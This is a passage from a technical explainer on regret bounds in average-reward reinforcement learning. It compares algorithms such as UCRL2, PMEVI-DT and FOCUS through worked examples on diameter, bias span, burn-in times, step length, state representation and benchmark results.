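In a second test, with three states, one of them unreachable, TUCRL's regret rose in sudden jumps when the algorithm resumed its search for the unreachable state. The jumps became rarer over time, but total regret still grew with √T, whereas SCAL's regret seemed to grow only logarithmically.

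### Why logarithmic regret can take exponentially long

Any algorithm that learns reasonably fast must have jumps like TUCRL's. Fruit and colleagues prove this with an example like the old machine with an optional upgrade. Suppose the old machine gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the new one gives 1. Each attempt to upgrade gives no reward for that step and succeeds with an unknown probability p. If p is positive, the best policy is to keep trying, and the diameter is 1/p. If p is zero, the best policy is never to try, because every attempt loses 0.5.

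No algorithm can provide both of the guarantees an operator would like. The first is that, if the upgrade is possible, regret falls below T/6 after a number of steps polynomial in the diameter. The second is that, if the upgrade is impossible, regret grows no faster than some power of log T.

When the upgrade is impossible, regret is half the number of attempts, so an operator with logarithmic regret can make only about log T attempts in T steps. But when the upgrade works once in D attempts, the operator needs about D of them. With D = 100, an even chance of success takes 69 attempts. At log T attempts in T steps, the operator reaches the 69th after about e⁶⁹ steps, or roughly 10³⁰. Until then, the operator more likely than not still has the old machine and is losing half the available reward. An operator who allows √T attempts reaches the 69th after about 4,800 steps.

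This does not contradict UCRL2's logarithmic bound, which assumes that the diameter is finite, because it applies to an agent that cannot assume this. Fruit and colleagues argue that such an agent should accept √T regret and learn in a reasonable time. That seems clearly right for any agent with a limited lifetime, since the alternative can require 10³⁰ steps, more than any such agent will run.

### When recovery time has no limit

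The lower bounds above hold D fixed as T grows. We can also fix the lifetime T and find which diameters make it too short. Zamir and colleagues' theorem shows that whenever D is at least 32T/(SA), any algorithm has a regret of T/4 in some environment. For a machine with ten conditions and ten buttons that will run for a year, the threshold is 117 days. Unless the operator can rule out environments in which some state takes that long to reach, no algorithm can guarantee a loss of less than a quarter of the reward.

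In larger environments, a much smaller diameter rules out such a guarantee for the year. With 1,000 conditions and ten buttons, 28 hours is enough. The operator could cross this environment hundreds of times in a year, but a year is still too short to search so many places.

It follows that if D has no upper limit, no lifetime is long enough. Hira, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs*, prove a result of this kind for a different learning problem. In a Markovian bandit, each slot machine has an internal state that changes over time. In the paper's version, the player sees only the rewards and may have to wait for a particular reward before switching machines. One application is a sender choosing among communication channels that drift between working and failing. Regret compares the player's rewards with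 those from playing the best single machine throughout.

Hira and colleagues show that for every algorithm and every lifetime T, there is a Markovian bandit on which the algorithm's regret is at least 11T/4800. To prove their lower bounds, they take an ordinary slot machine and add a hidden jackpot, a state that pays the full reward forever and that the machine enters with a small probability on each play. If that probability is around 1/T, someone who plays the machine for the whole lifetime has a good chance of reaching the jackpot, but someone who tries it only briefly will probably see nothing unusual. A rarer jackpot has the same effect over a longer lifetime.

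The guaranteed loss is small, at 0.23% of the maximum reward, or 23 steps in 10,000. But the percentage doesn't fall as the lifetime grows, so the player's worst-case average loss never approaches zero.

If the player knows a limit on how slow the machines can be, the usual kind of guarantee is possible again. When D is at least the bias span of each machine plus one, and at least the average wait before the player may switch, Hira and colleagues' algorithm has a worst-case regret of order D√(BT log T) for B machines. With D = 100 and ten machines, and ignoring the constant, this falls below T after about 1.4 million plays, or 16 days at one per second. The number of hidden states does not appear in the bound, so the player needs to know nothing about the machines' inner workings except how slow they can be.

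### Between DSA and D²SA

Zamir and colleagues combine their result with the older one to show that no algorithm can have worst-case regret below the order of √(HSAT) + HSA. Here H is the bias span, which in these hard environments equals the diameter up to a constant factor. The first term is the regret from telling similar options apart, and the second is the regret from searching. They conjecture that the best possible algorithm could come close to this lower bound, at least if it is given H. Without H, the lower bound is higher.

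The table compares this floor with the two upper rates for the ten-button machine, all as shares of the maximum reward. The second column shows the larger of two unavoidable losses, one from the maze and one from Shihab and colleagues' theorem. The upper rates leave out constants and logarithms.

| Lifetime | Loss that every algorithm suffers somewhere | Rate √(DSAT) | Rate D√(SAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
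| 312 steps (5 minutes) | 96% | over 100% | over 100% |
| 10⁴ steps (3 hours) | 33% | 100% | over 100% |
| 10⁶ steps (12 days) | 0.36% | 10% | 100% |
| 10⁸ steps (3 years) | 0.02% | 1% | 10% |

In the first few minutes, no algorithm can guarantee good performance on all machines of this size. For lifetimes from about DSA to D²SA, no known lower bound rules out an algorithm that does well on all of them, but the rate D√(SAT) does not guarantee that one exists. By the twelfth day, the unavoidable loss is only 0.36%, while D√(SAT) still allows the operator to lose everything. After that, this weaker rate begins to rule out a total loss.

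The upper end of this range is D times the lower end, so the range is very wide in slow environments. If D is a million steps instead of 100, DSA is about three years and D²SA is about three million years. A machine with a working life of 20 years would spend most of it in this range. A bound of √(DSAT) would be informative over nearly all of the range if it held from the start, but the algorithms that achieve this rate have extra terms in their bounds, and those terms can be larger than √(DSAT) in a short lifetime.

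## Lower-order terms and the cost of not knowing how slow recovery is

The lower-order terms in a regret bound grow more slowly with the lifetime T than the leading term, or do not grow at all. Here the leading term is √(hSAT), where h is the bias span. The burn-in is the lifetime after which a bound follows the best possible rate. It is easy to confuse with the threshold time, the lifetime at which the bound drops below T and starts to rule anything out.

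For the ten-button machine, we take h = 100, the largest span that a diameter of 100 allows. Most of the running times below leave out constants and logarithms, so they are better for comparing algorithms than for planning a deployment.

### A burn-in of 10⁸⁰ steps

The bound that Boone and Zhang prove for PMEVI-DT is, up to constants and logarithms,

√(hSAT) + h·S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20).

For the ten-button machine, this is 100·T^0.5 + 10⁶·T^0.45. The first term grows only slightly faster than the second, and catches up when T^0.05 = 10⁴, at T = 10⁸⁰ steps, or about 3 × 10⁷² years. Zamir and colleagues point out that in general the burn-in is h¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰.

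The threshold time is far shorter. The second term makes up nearly all of the bound at that point, so we can find it by setting 10⁶·T^0.45 equal to T. This gives T^0.55 = 10⁶, so T is about 8 × 10¹⁰ steps, or 2,600 years.

UCRL2 shows that the burn-in is a poor measure of a bound's usefulness. Its bound never reaches the best rate, so it has no burn-in, yet its rate of DS√(AT) falls below T after 10⁷ steps, or four months. On these formulas, PMEVI-DT's bound becomes smaller than UCRL2's only after about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps, which is longer than any machine could run. Until then, UCRL2 has the better guarantee despite its worse rate.

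Boone and Zhang's theorem for PMEVI-DT multiplies the second term of the regret bound by log²(SAT/δ), where δ controls the probability that the guarantee fails. With δ = 0.05, including the logarithms raises the threshold from 8 × 10¹⁰ steps to about 10¹⁷, or three billion years at one step per second.

EBF, the earlier algorithm with the best rate, also has a long burn-in. Zamir and colleagues give it as h⁶S⁴A⁴ + h⁶S⁶A² + h³S¹²A³, or about 10²¹ steps for the ten-button machine. This burn-in casts doubt on the figure of 3,300 years, when EBF's published bound falls below T. Zhang and Ji's theorem requires a minimum lifetime that they do not specify, and if that minimum is anywhere near the burn-in, the theorem does not yet apply at 3,300 years.

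### Where PMEVI-DT's extra term comes from

The exponent of 9/20 arises because PMEVI-DT is not given h. It instead uses T^(1/5) as an upper bound on the span. In the proof, errors in the estimated state values contribute roughly this bound times the square root of the regret. Regret grows as T^(1/2), so its square root grows as T^(1/4), and the product grows as T^(1/5) × T^(1/4) = T^(9/20).

The theorem applies only if the true span h is within the cap, which requires a lifetime of at least h⁵ steps. For h = 100, that is 10¹⁰ steps, or 317 years, which is less than the threshold time. For h = 1,000, it is 10¹⁵ steps, or 32 million years, and the cap becomes the main obstacle.

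Like EBF, PMEVI-DT uses its trips between states to learn how much they differ in value, but this takes a long time. In a lifetime of 10¹⁰ steps, with δ = 0.05, its margin of error for two states is at least 5.5 × 10⁷ divided by the number of trips. The cap already limits the difference to 100, so the trips add no information until the agent has made about 550,000. At 100 steps per trip, that takes nearly two years for a single pair of states.

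Boone and Zhang saw this slow start in simulations of river-swim, a small standard test in which the agent must move upstream to reach the best reward. With five states, adding their new subroutine to older algorithms made almost no difference, because most of the regret built up before the value estimates became useful. In a three-state version, they gave PMEVI-DT lower bounds on the differences in value between neighbouring states, and its early regret fell sharply.

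### How FOCUS works

FOCUS, the algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, makes no attempt to measure differences in value between states. It simply refuses to believe that they exceed a limit H, which the operator sets in advance. The algorithm treats the rewards as known and repeats five steps:

1. For each state-action pair, it counts the visits so far and estimates the probability of each next state.
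2. It gives each pair an optimistic value, made up of the immediate reward, the average value of the next state and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate.
3. It clips the values of the states. If a state's value is more than H above the lowest one, FOCUS reduces it to exactly H above.
4. It recalculates the values from the clipped ones, again and again, until they settle.
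5. It takes the action with the highest value in each state until the number of visits to some pair reaches a power of two. Then it starts again at step 1.

The values are discounted, so a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k of its size, where γ is slightly below 1. FOCUS sets γ = 1 − 1/T, so even a reward at the end of the lifetime keeps about 37% of its weight. Discounting adds at most 2h to the regret, or 200 steps for the ten-button machine.

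Clipping limits the agent's optimism. Without it, an untested button could seem to lead to a state worth up to T steps of extra reward, and the agent would keep searching for that state. A lower H makes the agent settle sooner for what it has already found.

The repetition in step 4 matters because the values start out far too high. Earlier algorithms of this type start every pair at 1/(1 − γ) and recalculate once per time step, so they need about 1/(1 − γ) steps to bring the values down to what the data support. With γ = 1 − 1/T, that is T steps, the agent's whole lifetime. FOCUS finishes the calculation each time it updates, and it updates at most 2,700 times in 10⁸ steps on the ten-button machine.

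### From 38 hours to three years

If the operator knows h and sets H to 2h, FOCUS has a regret bound of √(hSAT) + hS²A. For the ten-button machine, this is 100√T + 10⁵, which falls below T after about 137,000 steps, or 38 hours. The burn-in is longer, because a fixed extra term f equals the leading term only when T = f²/(hSA), which here is hS³A, or a million steps.

The operator doesn't need to know h exactly. An overestimate increases the extra term proportionally but doesn't change the leading term. If H is ten times too high, the threshold rises from 38 hours to about 13 days. An underestimate is more serious because the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

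An operator who doesn't know h can let the limit grow with the lifetime. Zamir and colleagues set H to √(T/(S³A)) and prove a bound of about √(hSAT) + h²S³A. The second term is the trivial bound for lifetimes shorter than h²S³A, when the limit may be too low for the true span and the operator may lose everything. For the ten-button machine, T must reach 10⁸ steps, or about three years, to get past this period. At that point the leading term is only 1% of T, so the guarantee goes almost at once from nothing to a loss of at most 1%.

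In a one-year run on the ten-button machine, H would be about 56 and PMEVI-DT's cap would be about 32. Both are below the true span of 100, so neither theorem applies.

| Algorithm | Operator must supply a limit on h? | Burn-in | Bound falls below T |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | No | Never reaches the best rate | 10⁷ steps (4 months) |
| EBF | Yes | 10²¹ steps | By 10²¹ steps at the latest |
| PMEVI-DT | No | 10⁸⁰ steps | 8 × 10¹⁰ steps (2,600 years) |
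| FOCUS, h known | Yes | 10⁶ steps (12 days) | 1.4 × 10⁵ steps (38 hours) |
| FOCUS, h unknown | No | 10⁸ steps (3 years) | 10⁸ steps (3 years) |

The 38-hour figure would not hold if constants were included. FOCUS's bonus for a state-action pair is at least 32·H·log(9S²AT/δ) divided by the number of visits. With H = 200, T = 137,000 and δ = 0.05, the bonus stays above 1, the largest possible reward for a step, until the pair has had about 153,000 visits, which is more than the 137,000 steps in the whole run.

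Nobody seems to have worked out the true constants. In August 2026, five months after FOCUS appeared, Shihab and colleagues compared the published bounds and listed PMEVI-DT's constant as "not isolated". They declined to state a constant for their own optimistic learner because parts of the proof remain open. They also warn against directly comparing bounds for algorithms that must be given a limit on the span with bounds for algorithms that don't need one.

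### Why deterministic machines are easier

Another advantage of FOCUS is that the leading term of its bound shrinks when transitions are less random. More precisely, that term is √(SA·Var), where Var is the variance in the value of the next state, summed over all T steps. Var is at most about hT, which gives the familiar √(hSAT). In a deterministic MDP, where each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, Var is zero and the leading term vanishes.

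An agent can benefit from this without knowing that its environment is deterministic, because its bonus depends on the variance it estimates. After n visits to a state-action pair, the bonus is the larger of two terms, one proportional to √(v/n), where v is the estimated variance, and the other proportional to H/n. If a button has always done the same thing, v is zero and only the H/n term is left. Over a million presses, 1/n adds up to about 14, compared with about 2,000 for 1/√n. The total regret therefore grows with the logarithm of the agent's lifetime.

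With h known, the bound for a deterministic MDP is hSA, apart from constants and logarithms. A deterministic machine with ten conditions has a diameter of at most nine presses, not 100, because the shortest route between two conditions never visits any condition twice. The span is then at most nine too, so hSA is at most 900 steps, or 15 minutes, however long the machine runs. For a random machine with the same span, √(hSAT) is 300,000 steps over a lifetime of 10⁸ steps.

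An operator who doesn't know h loses this benefit. The limit H then grows with √T, so the agent allows for undiscovered states of increasing value, and the bound grows as √(SAT) even if nothing is random.

### Two environments that look the same

Zamir and colleagues show that some of the gap between 38 hours and three years is unavoidable when h is unknown, so a better proof could not close it entirely. Their argument uses two environments that an agent cannot tell apart without giving up reward to explore.

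Both environments amount to the old machine with an optional upgrade. The old machine again gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an attempt to upgrade gives no reward and succeeds once in K tries on average. In the first environment, the upgraded machine gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the operator keeps it. In the second, it gives a reward of 1 once and then turns back into the old machine.

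In the first environment, the best policy is to keep trying until the upgrade works, and the bias span is K. In the second, if K is above 2, the best policy is never to try, and the span is 0.5. An operator who knew that the span was at most 0.5 could rule out the first environment immediately, but one who didn't would have to install the upgrade to find out which environment it is in.

The cost of finding out follows in three steps:

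1. In the first environment, an operator who never gets the upgrade loses at least T/2. To keep the expected regret below T/4, the operator must therefore get it with probability above 1/2.
2. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/K, so this takes more than K/2 attempts on average.
3. The second environment looks the same until the first success, so the operator makes more than K/2 attempts there too. Each one loses 0.5, and a success wins back only 0.5. The expected regret is at least (K − 1)/4.

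So an algorithm that performs well in the first environment has a regret of about K/4 in the second. If the operator also wants regret of at most √T in the second environment, which is roughly the best achievable rate when the span is small, K can be at most about 4√T. For a machine that runs for a year at one step per second, that is 22,500 attempts, or just over six hours. If the upgrade takes longer than this on average, no algorithm that keeps regret below √T in the second environment can guarantee a loss of less than T/4 in the first. Yet an operator who knew the upgrade was genuine would gladly give up six hours to double the reward for the rest of the year.

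### The return of "span squared"

The same example shows why FOCUS's extra term contains h² when h is unknown. Suppose somebody claims that an algorithm can keep its regret to at most √(hT) + h in every environment of this small size without knowing h. Take T = 10⁸ and K = 30,000. In the first environment, the claimed bound is about 1.8 million, far below T/4, so the algorithm must try hard to get the upgrade. It then loses at least 7,500 in the second environment, where the bound is only about 7,072, so the claim is false.

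If the extra term is h² instead of h, the contradiction disappears. The regret bound for the first environment becomes about 9 × 10⁸, which is more than T, so the algorithm can ignore the upgrade without violating the bound. Zamir and colleagues prove in general that an algorithm that doesn't know the span cannot combine the best leading term with an extra term of the form SA·h^α with α below 2.

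In larger environments, the operator must also find the right state and action for the upgrade, which multiplies the regret from searching by about SA, so the regret in the second environment is at least on the order of KSA. An algorithm that keeps that regret to √(SAT) cannot do well in the first environment unless K is at most about √(T/(SA)). K is the span h in the first environment, so the lifetime T must be at least on the order of h²SA.

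When h is close to D, this is the rule of thumb D²SA again. It limits every algorithm that doesn't know the span and must achieve √(SAT) regret where the span is small, even though the rule came from a rate that better algorithms have since beaten. For the ten-button machine, h²SA is a million steps, or 12 days. FOCUS needs S² times as long, and nobody has shown whether that factor is necessary.

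The theorem shows how the wait scales, but it doesn't give a useful estimate in days. The proved constant for the regret in the second environment is 1/4000, and the theorem applies only when the span is at least 500. Even if the theorem covered the ten-button machine, this constant would reduce the minimum lifetime from a million steps to less than one.

The limit also depends on how much loss the operator will accept. In the second environment, accepting a loss of 1% of the year instead of √T raises the limit on K from six hours to about two weeks. For an agent with a single lifetime, that seems better than insisting on the best rate. Fruit and colleagues' argument against logarithmic regret leads to a similar conclusion.

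### Measuring the span or the diameter first

In *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024) prove that no number of samples depending only on S, A, h and the required accuracy is always enough for an agent that doesn't know h to estimate it first. This holds even with a simulator, which lets the agent test any action in any state without travelling there.

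Their example has three states and two ways to collect reward. The first is always easy to reach and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The second gives R per step but can take 1,000 steps to reach if the chance of getting there is 0.001 per step. If R is 0.499, the best policy ignores the second way, and the span is 0.5. If R is 0.501, the best policy depends on it, and the span is about 500. When each reward is either 0 or 1, telling these two cases apart takes on the order of a million samples, and that number grows without limit as R gets closer to 0.5.

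This harms the estimate more than the agent's reward, because choosing the wrong way of working when R is 0.501 loses only 0.001 per step. Zamir and colleagues note that, for finding a good policy with a simulator, recent work shows no gap between algorithms that know the span and algorithms that don't. The penalty for not knowing the span in their theorem arises because an online agent must collect reward while it searches.

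The diameter D is easier to estimate than h because it doesn't depend on rewards, so a slight change in a reward cannot make it jump. An upper bound on D is also an upper bound on h, so the operator can use it to set H. With a simulator, Tuynman and colleagues obtain an estimate between D and 4D from about D²S²A samples, or 10⁷ for the ten-button machine.

An online agent has to travel to each state it wants to test. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm, GOSPRL, that does this efficiently. It uses optimistic estimates of the transition probabilities to plan the quickest route to any state that still lacks samples, then tries an action there that still needs testing. Collecting n samples takes about nD + D^(3/2)·S²A steps, and they prove that no method can avoid the factor of D in the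 first term in the worst case.

Multiplying the simulator's 10⁷ samples by a travel time of 100 steps gives 10⁹ steps, or 32 years. Tuynman and colleagues give a smaller figure of D³SA for measuring the diameter online, which would be three years. But their complete method also finds a policy within ε of the best, and its bound is D²SA/ε² + D³S²A, where the second term alone comes to 32 years. The larger figure seems safer. They also prove that no online method for finding such a policy can have a running time polynomial in S, A and h alone, because D can be exponentially large while h stays small.

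By these figures, measuring the diameter first would take ten times as long on the ten-button machine as running FOCUS without knowing h. When h is close to D, measuring first is quicker only if D is smaller than the number of states.

Zamir and colleagues suggest a compromise, capping measurement at √(T/(S³A)) steps. If the estimate isn't ready by then, the agent goes ahead without it. This would restore the nearly constant regret of deterministic machines, but only in very long lifetimes. A deterministic machine with ten conditions, ten buttons and a diameter of nine would need to run for about 170 million years before the cap allowed enough time to measure the diameter.

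The operator can also limit in advance how long a journey the agent considers. Tarbouriech and colleagues give a version of GOSPRL that takes this limit, L, as input and discards states that are too hard to reach within it. L replaces D in its running time, which helps because D may be very large or infinite. With L set to about 1,000 steps, a year would be enough to try each of a machine's ten buttons once in every condition within the limit. The agent would still not know how long the remaining conditions take to reach, which could be an hour or a century.

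## Putting real numbers to a deployment

Applying the formulas to a particular agent requires its lifetime T, the number of states S and actions A, the diameter D (or an upper bound on the bias span), and the acceptable loss per step. T and A are usually easy to find. S depends on how the designer describes the world. D is the hardest to find because it is a worst case over every pair of states, including pairs that nobody has tried to travel between.

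Suppose an engineer knows the diameter D of the ten-button machine only to within a factor of three, between 33 and 300 seconds. DSA then lies between one and eight hours, which is good enough for planning, but D²SA lies between 31 hours and 104 days.

### Why shorter steps inflate the squared rule

The designer also chooses how long a step lasts. Suppose the operator of the ten-button machine presses a button ten times per second instead of once. A 100-second journey now takes 1,000 steps instead of 100, and the machine's lifetime also contains ten times as many steps. D and T both grow tenfold, so DSA/T stays the same, while D²SA/T grows by a factor of 10²/10 = 10.

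The same calculation works in clock time. If recovery takes d seconds and a step lasts τ seconds, then D = d/τ. Multiplying each threshold by τ converts it to seconds, so DSA becomes dSA and D²SA becomes d²SA/τ. The second threshold grows without limit as the steps get shorter.

The table applies this to the ten-button machine and to FOCUS, the algorithm with the shortest waits so far, again without constants and logarithms.

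| Length of a step | DSA | D²SA | FOCUS, span known | FOCUS, span unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 38 hours | 4 months |
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 38 hours | 3 years |
| 0.1 seconds | 2.8 hours | 4 months | 38 hours | 32 years |
| 0.01 seconds | 2.8 hours | 3 years | 38 hours | 317 years |

PMEVI-DT is even more sensitive to step length. Shortening each step from one second to a tenth of a second raises its minimum lifetime of h⁵ steps from 317 years to about three million years.

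The extra factor in the squared rule comes from proofs that allow for a swing of the full D in value at every step, which the variance-based proofs of the √(DSAT) bound avoid. The squared rule can't be a measure of how hard the machine is to learn, because an operator with fast buttons can recover the original machine by holding each button down for a second.

One result appears to be an exception. Zamir and colleagues showed that an algorithm needs at least on the order of h²SA steps if it doesn't know the span and must keep its regret near √(SAT) in easy environments. But this regret requirement gets stricter as steps get shorter. Over a year, √T is 94 minutes of lost reward with one-second steps and only 30 minutes with tenth-of-a-second steps. In their upgrade example, the slowest upgrade the operator can look for within that limit falls from about six hours to two.

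A figure for D²SA means little without the step length. A sensible choice is the longest step that still lets the agent react in time. If an alarm needs a response within two seconds, ten-second steps would improve the bound, but the agent could respond too late to prevent damage to the machine.

### Thirty yes-or-no features

Describing the world with n yes-or-no features gives 2ⁿ states. The next table assumes ten actions, a diameter of 100 steps and one step per second. Its third column uses Zamir and colleagues' lower bound, which applies to lifetimes up to DSA/32.

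| Features | States | Loss of a quarter unavoidable for | DSA | D²SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 9 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 1 year | 33 years | 3,300 years |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1,060 years | 34,000 years | 3.4 million years |

Thirty features is a tiny description, the same size as a black-and-white picture of six pixels by five. Each additional feature doubles every threshold, even if the feature is irrelevant to the task, like the colour of the factory's walls.

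A diameter of 100 is also optimistically low for so many states. If each of the 30 features were set by a fair coin toss at every step, whatever the agent did, a given combination would turn up about once in a billion steps, so D would be about a billion.

### What structure buys

These thresholds assume that the agent can learn nothing about one state from its experience in another. In real environments it usually can, and several kinds of model make use of this.

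A factored model treats the state as n components with K values each and learns how each component behaves. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi, 2023) summarises the results for such models, in which nK roughly replaces S in the regret bounds. For 20 yes-or-no features, that is 40 instead of a million, and DSA falls from 33 years to 11 hours. For 30 features, it falls from 34,000 years to 17 hours. The designer has to know which components influence which, and each must depend on only a few others. If one light depends on all 20 switches, for example, the agent still has a million cases to learn for that light.

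A linear model assumes that a weighted sum of d known features predicts what happens next. Anselmi and colleagues quote a bound of √(d³H³T) for tasks that reset every H steps. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but the cubed terms make it large. With d = 20 and H = 100, it falls below T after 8 × 10⁹ steps, or 250 years, which is longer than DSA gives for 20 yes-or-no features. With d = 5, it takes four years. Since H³ grows faster than D², shortening the steps also worsens this bound more than it worsens the squared rule.

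Some states may only record progress through a task, such as whether a robot has fetched a part, fitted it and tested it. A reward machine represents these stages separately from the physical world. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) gives an algorithm that, when the stages follow fixed rules, improves on UCRL2's regret bound by a factor equal to the number of stages. The threshold is the square of the bound's coefficient, so with ten stages the threshold would fall by a factor of about 100.

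The biggest gains come where the diameter is large for reasons that hardly affect the reward. Anselmi and colleagues study a processor that chooses its speed while jobs arrive in a queue. Jobs that miss their deadlines drop out, so a long queue is very unlikely, and even the policy that reaches one fastest takes an enormous time. The diameter D is at least of order S^(S−2), which is around 10⁸ steps with ten states and 10²³ with 20. With ten states and ten speeds, DSA is around 10¹⁰ steps.

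Yet a slightly modified UCRL2, given the possible transitions in advance, has a regret bound of √(E·AT) on these queues once T is large. E depends on how often the queue reaches each length, but stays bounded however many states there are. A nearly full queue is so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the average reward, so the agent doesn't need to learn how to handle it. The lower bound of √(DSAT) remains true, but its proof uses environments that are nothing like a queue.

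### Measured diameters

For small environments, a program can calculate the diameter exactly. Colosseum, the software package from Conserva and Rauber's *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), does this by solving a separate planning problem for each destination. The calculation needs the full table of transition probabilities, and anyone who has that table doesn't need a learning agent to discover it. It also takes about S^3.5·A operations for S states and A actions, which is around 10²² operations for an environment with 20 yes-or-no features and ten actions.

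Conserva and Rauber's benchmark contains 20 environments in each of four settings, with diameters between 20 and 100 steps. They chose that range to be challenging but manageable, so it isn't evidence of how long recovery takes in other environments. Two of the settings, communicating and ergodic, have no resets. In the communicating setting, the agent controls its own moves. In the ergodic setting, the environment sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one, so every state keeps recurring whatever the agent does.

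UCRL2 ran for 500,000 steps in each environment, with 20 repetitions, and its proven regret bound was vacuous in every run. Even in an environment with two states, two actions and a diameter of 20, UCRL2 would need 78 million steps before the bound fell below the number of steps, T, allowing a 5% chance that the bound fails.

UCRL2 seems to have done far better than that. On a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst, its average regret was 0.17 in the ergodic environments and 0.28 in the communicating ones. But these scores measure the policy UCRL2 believed to be best at the time, which is often different from the one it was following to explore. Regret in the theorems depends on the reward the agent actually collects, which Conserva and Rauber report separately, and the difference can be huge. In all the examples below, UCRL2 finished every run within the ten-minute time limit.

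| Environment | Reward collected | Reward its current best policy would earn |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, ergodic | 4% | 74% |
| SimpleGrid, ergodic | 24% | 99% |
| FrozenLake, ergodic | 41% | 99% |
| RiverSwim, ergodic | 85% | 100% |
| RiverSwim, communicating | 99% | 100% |

In the last row, UCRL2 lost only about 1% of the reward, even though the agent's lifetime was at least 150 times too short for its regret bound to be non-vacuous. In DeepSea, where a single wrong turn on the way down forfeits the large reward until the next descent, UCRL2 lost nearly all of the reward, so the vacuous bound was a fair description of that run.

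Conserva and Rauber also tuned each algorithm's settings beforehand, trying 50 combinations on 84 practice environments. An agent with a single lifetime can't do that for itself.

### Why practice often beats the theory

Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison of bounds with observed training times helps explain why agents so often succeed early. In each of their 155 deterministic environments, they rated every action by the reward an agent would collect if it took that action and then acted at random. Always choosing the highest-rated action was optimal in 104 environments. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

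In many benchmark games, therefore, a good move tends to improve the score even if the player moves at random afterwards, so random play shows which moves are good. Worst-case theorems also have to cover environments like the maze with one useful button, where random play reveals almost nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure of difficulty called the effective horizon, which is roughly how many moves ahead an agent must search before random play becomes a reliable guide. The term has a different meaning when future rewards are discounted. A bound based on their measure was typically within a factor of 31 of PPO's training time. Its rank correlation with that time was 0.81, compared with 0.26 for the bound that came closest in absolute terms.

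The pattern holds under some randomness. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action. Rating actions through random play could still nearly solve more than half of the games. A simple algorithm based on this idea that explores purely at random matched PPO and DQN in 85% of the environments that both could solve, and never succeeded where both failed.

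All of these games restart after a fixed number of steps (at most 200 in the deterministic set), so a mistake ruins only one short episode. An agent that explored at random on a machine that takes a million steps to repair would spend most of its steps waiting for repairs.

The diameter also misses much of what makes learning hard for neural networks. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained DQN on four types of game, ranging from grids with fewer than 100 states to versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions. They then tried to predict DQN's regret from the diameter, two other measures of difficulty, the type of game and the form of the input. Their model explained 9% of the variation in regret. Separate models for each form of input explained 60% when the agent received a list of numbers describing the state, and 30% when it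 received an image.

On one four-by-four grid, DQN scored 1.00 when given coordinates and 0.10 when given an image of the same grid. S, A and D were identical in both cases, so no formula using only those quantities could have predicted the difference. In the large games, however, DQN did better with images.

Other bounds use features of the particular environment instead of the worst case. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025), for example, uses the randomness of the transitions and the gaps in value between good and bad actions. Such bounds can be much smaller, but applying them requires more numbers, including the gaps, which are part of what the agent is trying to learn.

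### How slow can recovery be?

When planning a deployment, it is often more useful to fix the lifetime and calculate how slow recovery can be. The table gives the results for an environment with 1,000 states, ten actions and one step per second. The first row uses the length of a Colosseum run, and the other two lifetimes are illustrative.

| Lifetime | √(DSAT) is informative if D is below | D√(SAT) is informative if D is below | No algorithm can guarantee a loss under a quarter if D can reach |
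|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 steps (6 days) | 50 seconds | 7 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 1 year | 53 minutes | 56 seconds | 28 hours |
| 10 years | 9 hours | 3 minutes | 12 days |

A delivery robot that sometimes has to wait until the next morning for someone to free it has a diameter of perhaps 15 hours. Over one year, that falls between the 53-minute and 28-hour thresholds, so the rate √(DSAT) gives no guarantee, but the lower bound does not rule out an algorithm with a useful one. If the robot might have to wait a week for a spare part, no algorithm could guarantee even three-quarters of the reward in every environment of this size.

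The first two columns of limits leave out constants, so they are optimistic. The third includes its constant and is the only one that can settle a decision by itself, because it shows that the operator must either rule out slow recoveries or know more about the environment than its size.

### Many copies at once

A company that deploys N copies of an agent and pools their data collects experience N times as fast, but each copy still has to get out of a bad state on its own.

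The ten-button maze shows both effects. A lone operator loses about 3,560 steps finding which of the 72 candidate buttons leads to the good state. With 100 mazes running side by side, one operator finds the button after about 36 steps and tells the rest. The others must still press it about 50 times on average before it works, so each loses around 90 steps. With 1,000 mazes, each loses around 55 steps. The loss can never fall below the 51 steps that an expert loses.

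UCRL2's regret bound behaves in a similar way if we adapt its proof to N copies that share every observation immediately. Without most of the constants, the regret per copy is about

DS√(AT/N) + DSA·log₂(8NT/(SA)).

The first term is the regret from estimation errors, which shrinks as the copies pool more data. The second is the regret from changing policies. After each change, every copy may need up to D steps to move into position for the new policy, and adding copies doesn't reduce that number.

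For the ten-button machine, this rough bound falls below T after about 120 days with one copy, five days with 100 copies and three and a half days with 10,000. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 therefore saves only about a day and a half.

Copies that run the same policy also make the same mistakes at the same time, before pooled data can help them. Suppose a factory has 1,000 of the two-button machines, each with a repair time of 1,000 steps. If it starts them all at once and every operator guesses, the expected loss is 500 steps per machine, or 500,000 in total. If it starts one machine first and the rest a step later, the others can use the first machine's result to choose the right button. The expected loss is then 500 steps for the first machine and one step of delay for each of the others, about 1,500 in total.

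### Training before deployment

An agent that trains in a simulator makes its early mistakes without real-world consequences. It can also reset the simulator instead of waiting for a repair, so it collects data much faster than in the real environment about states that take a long time to recover from.

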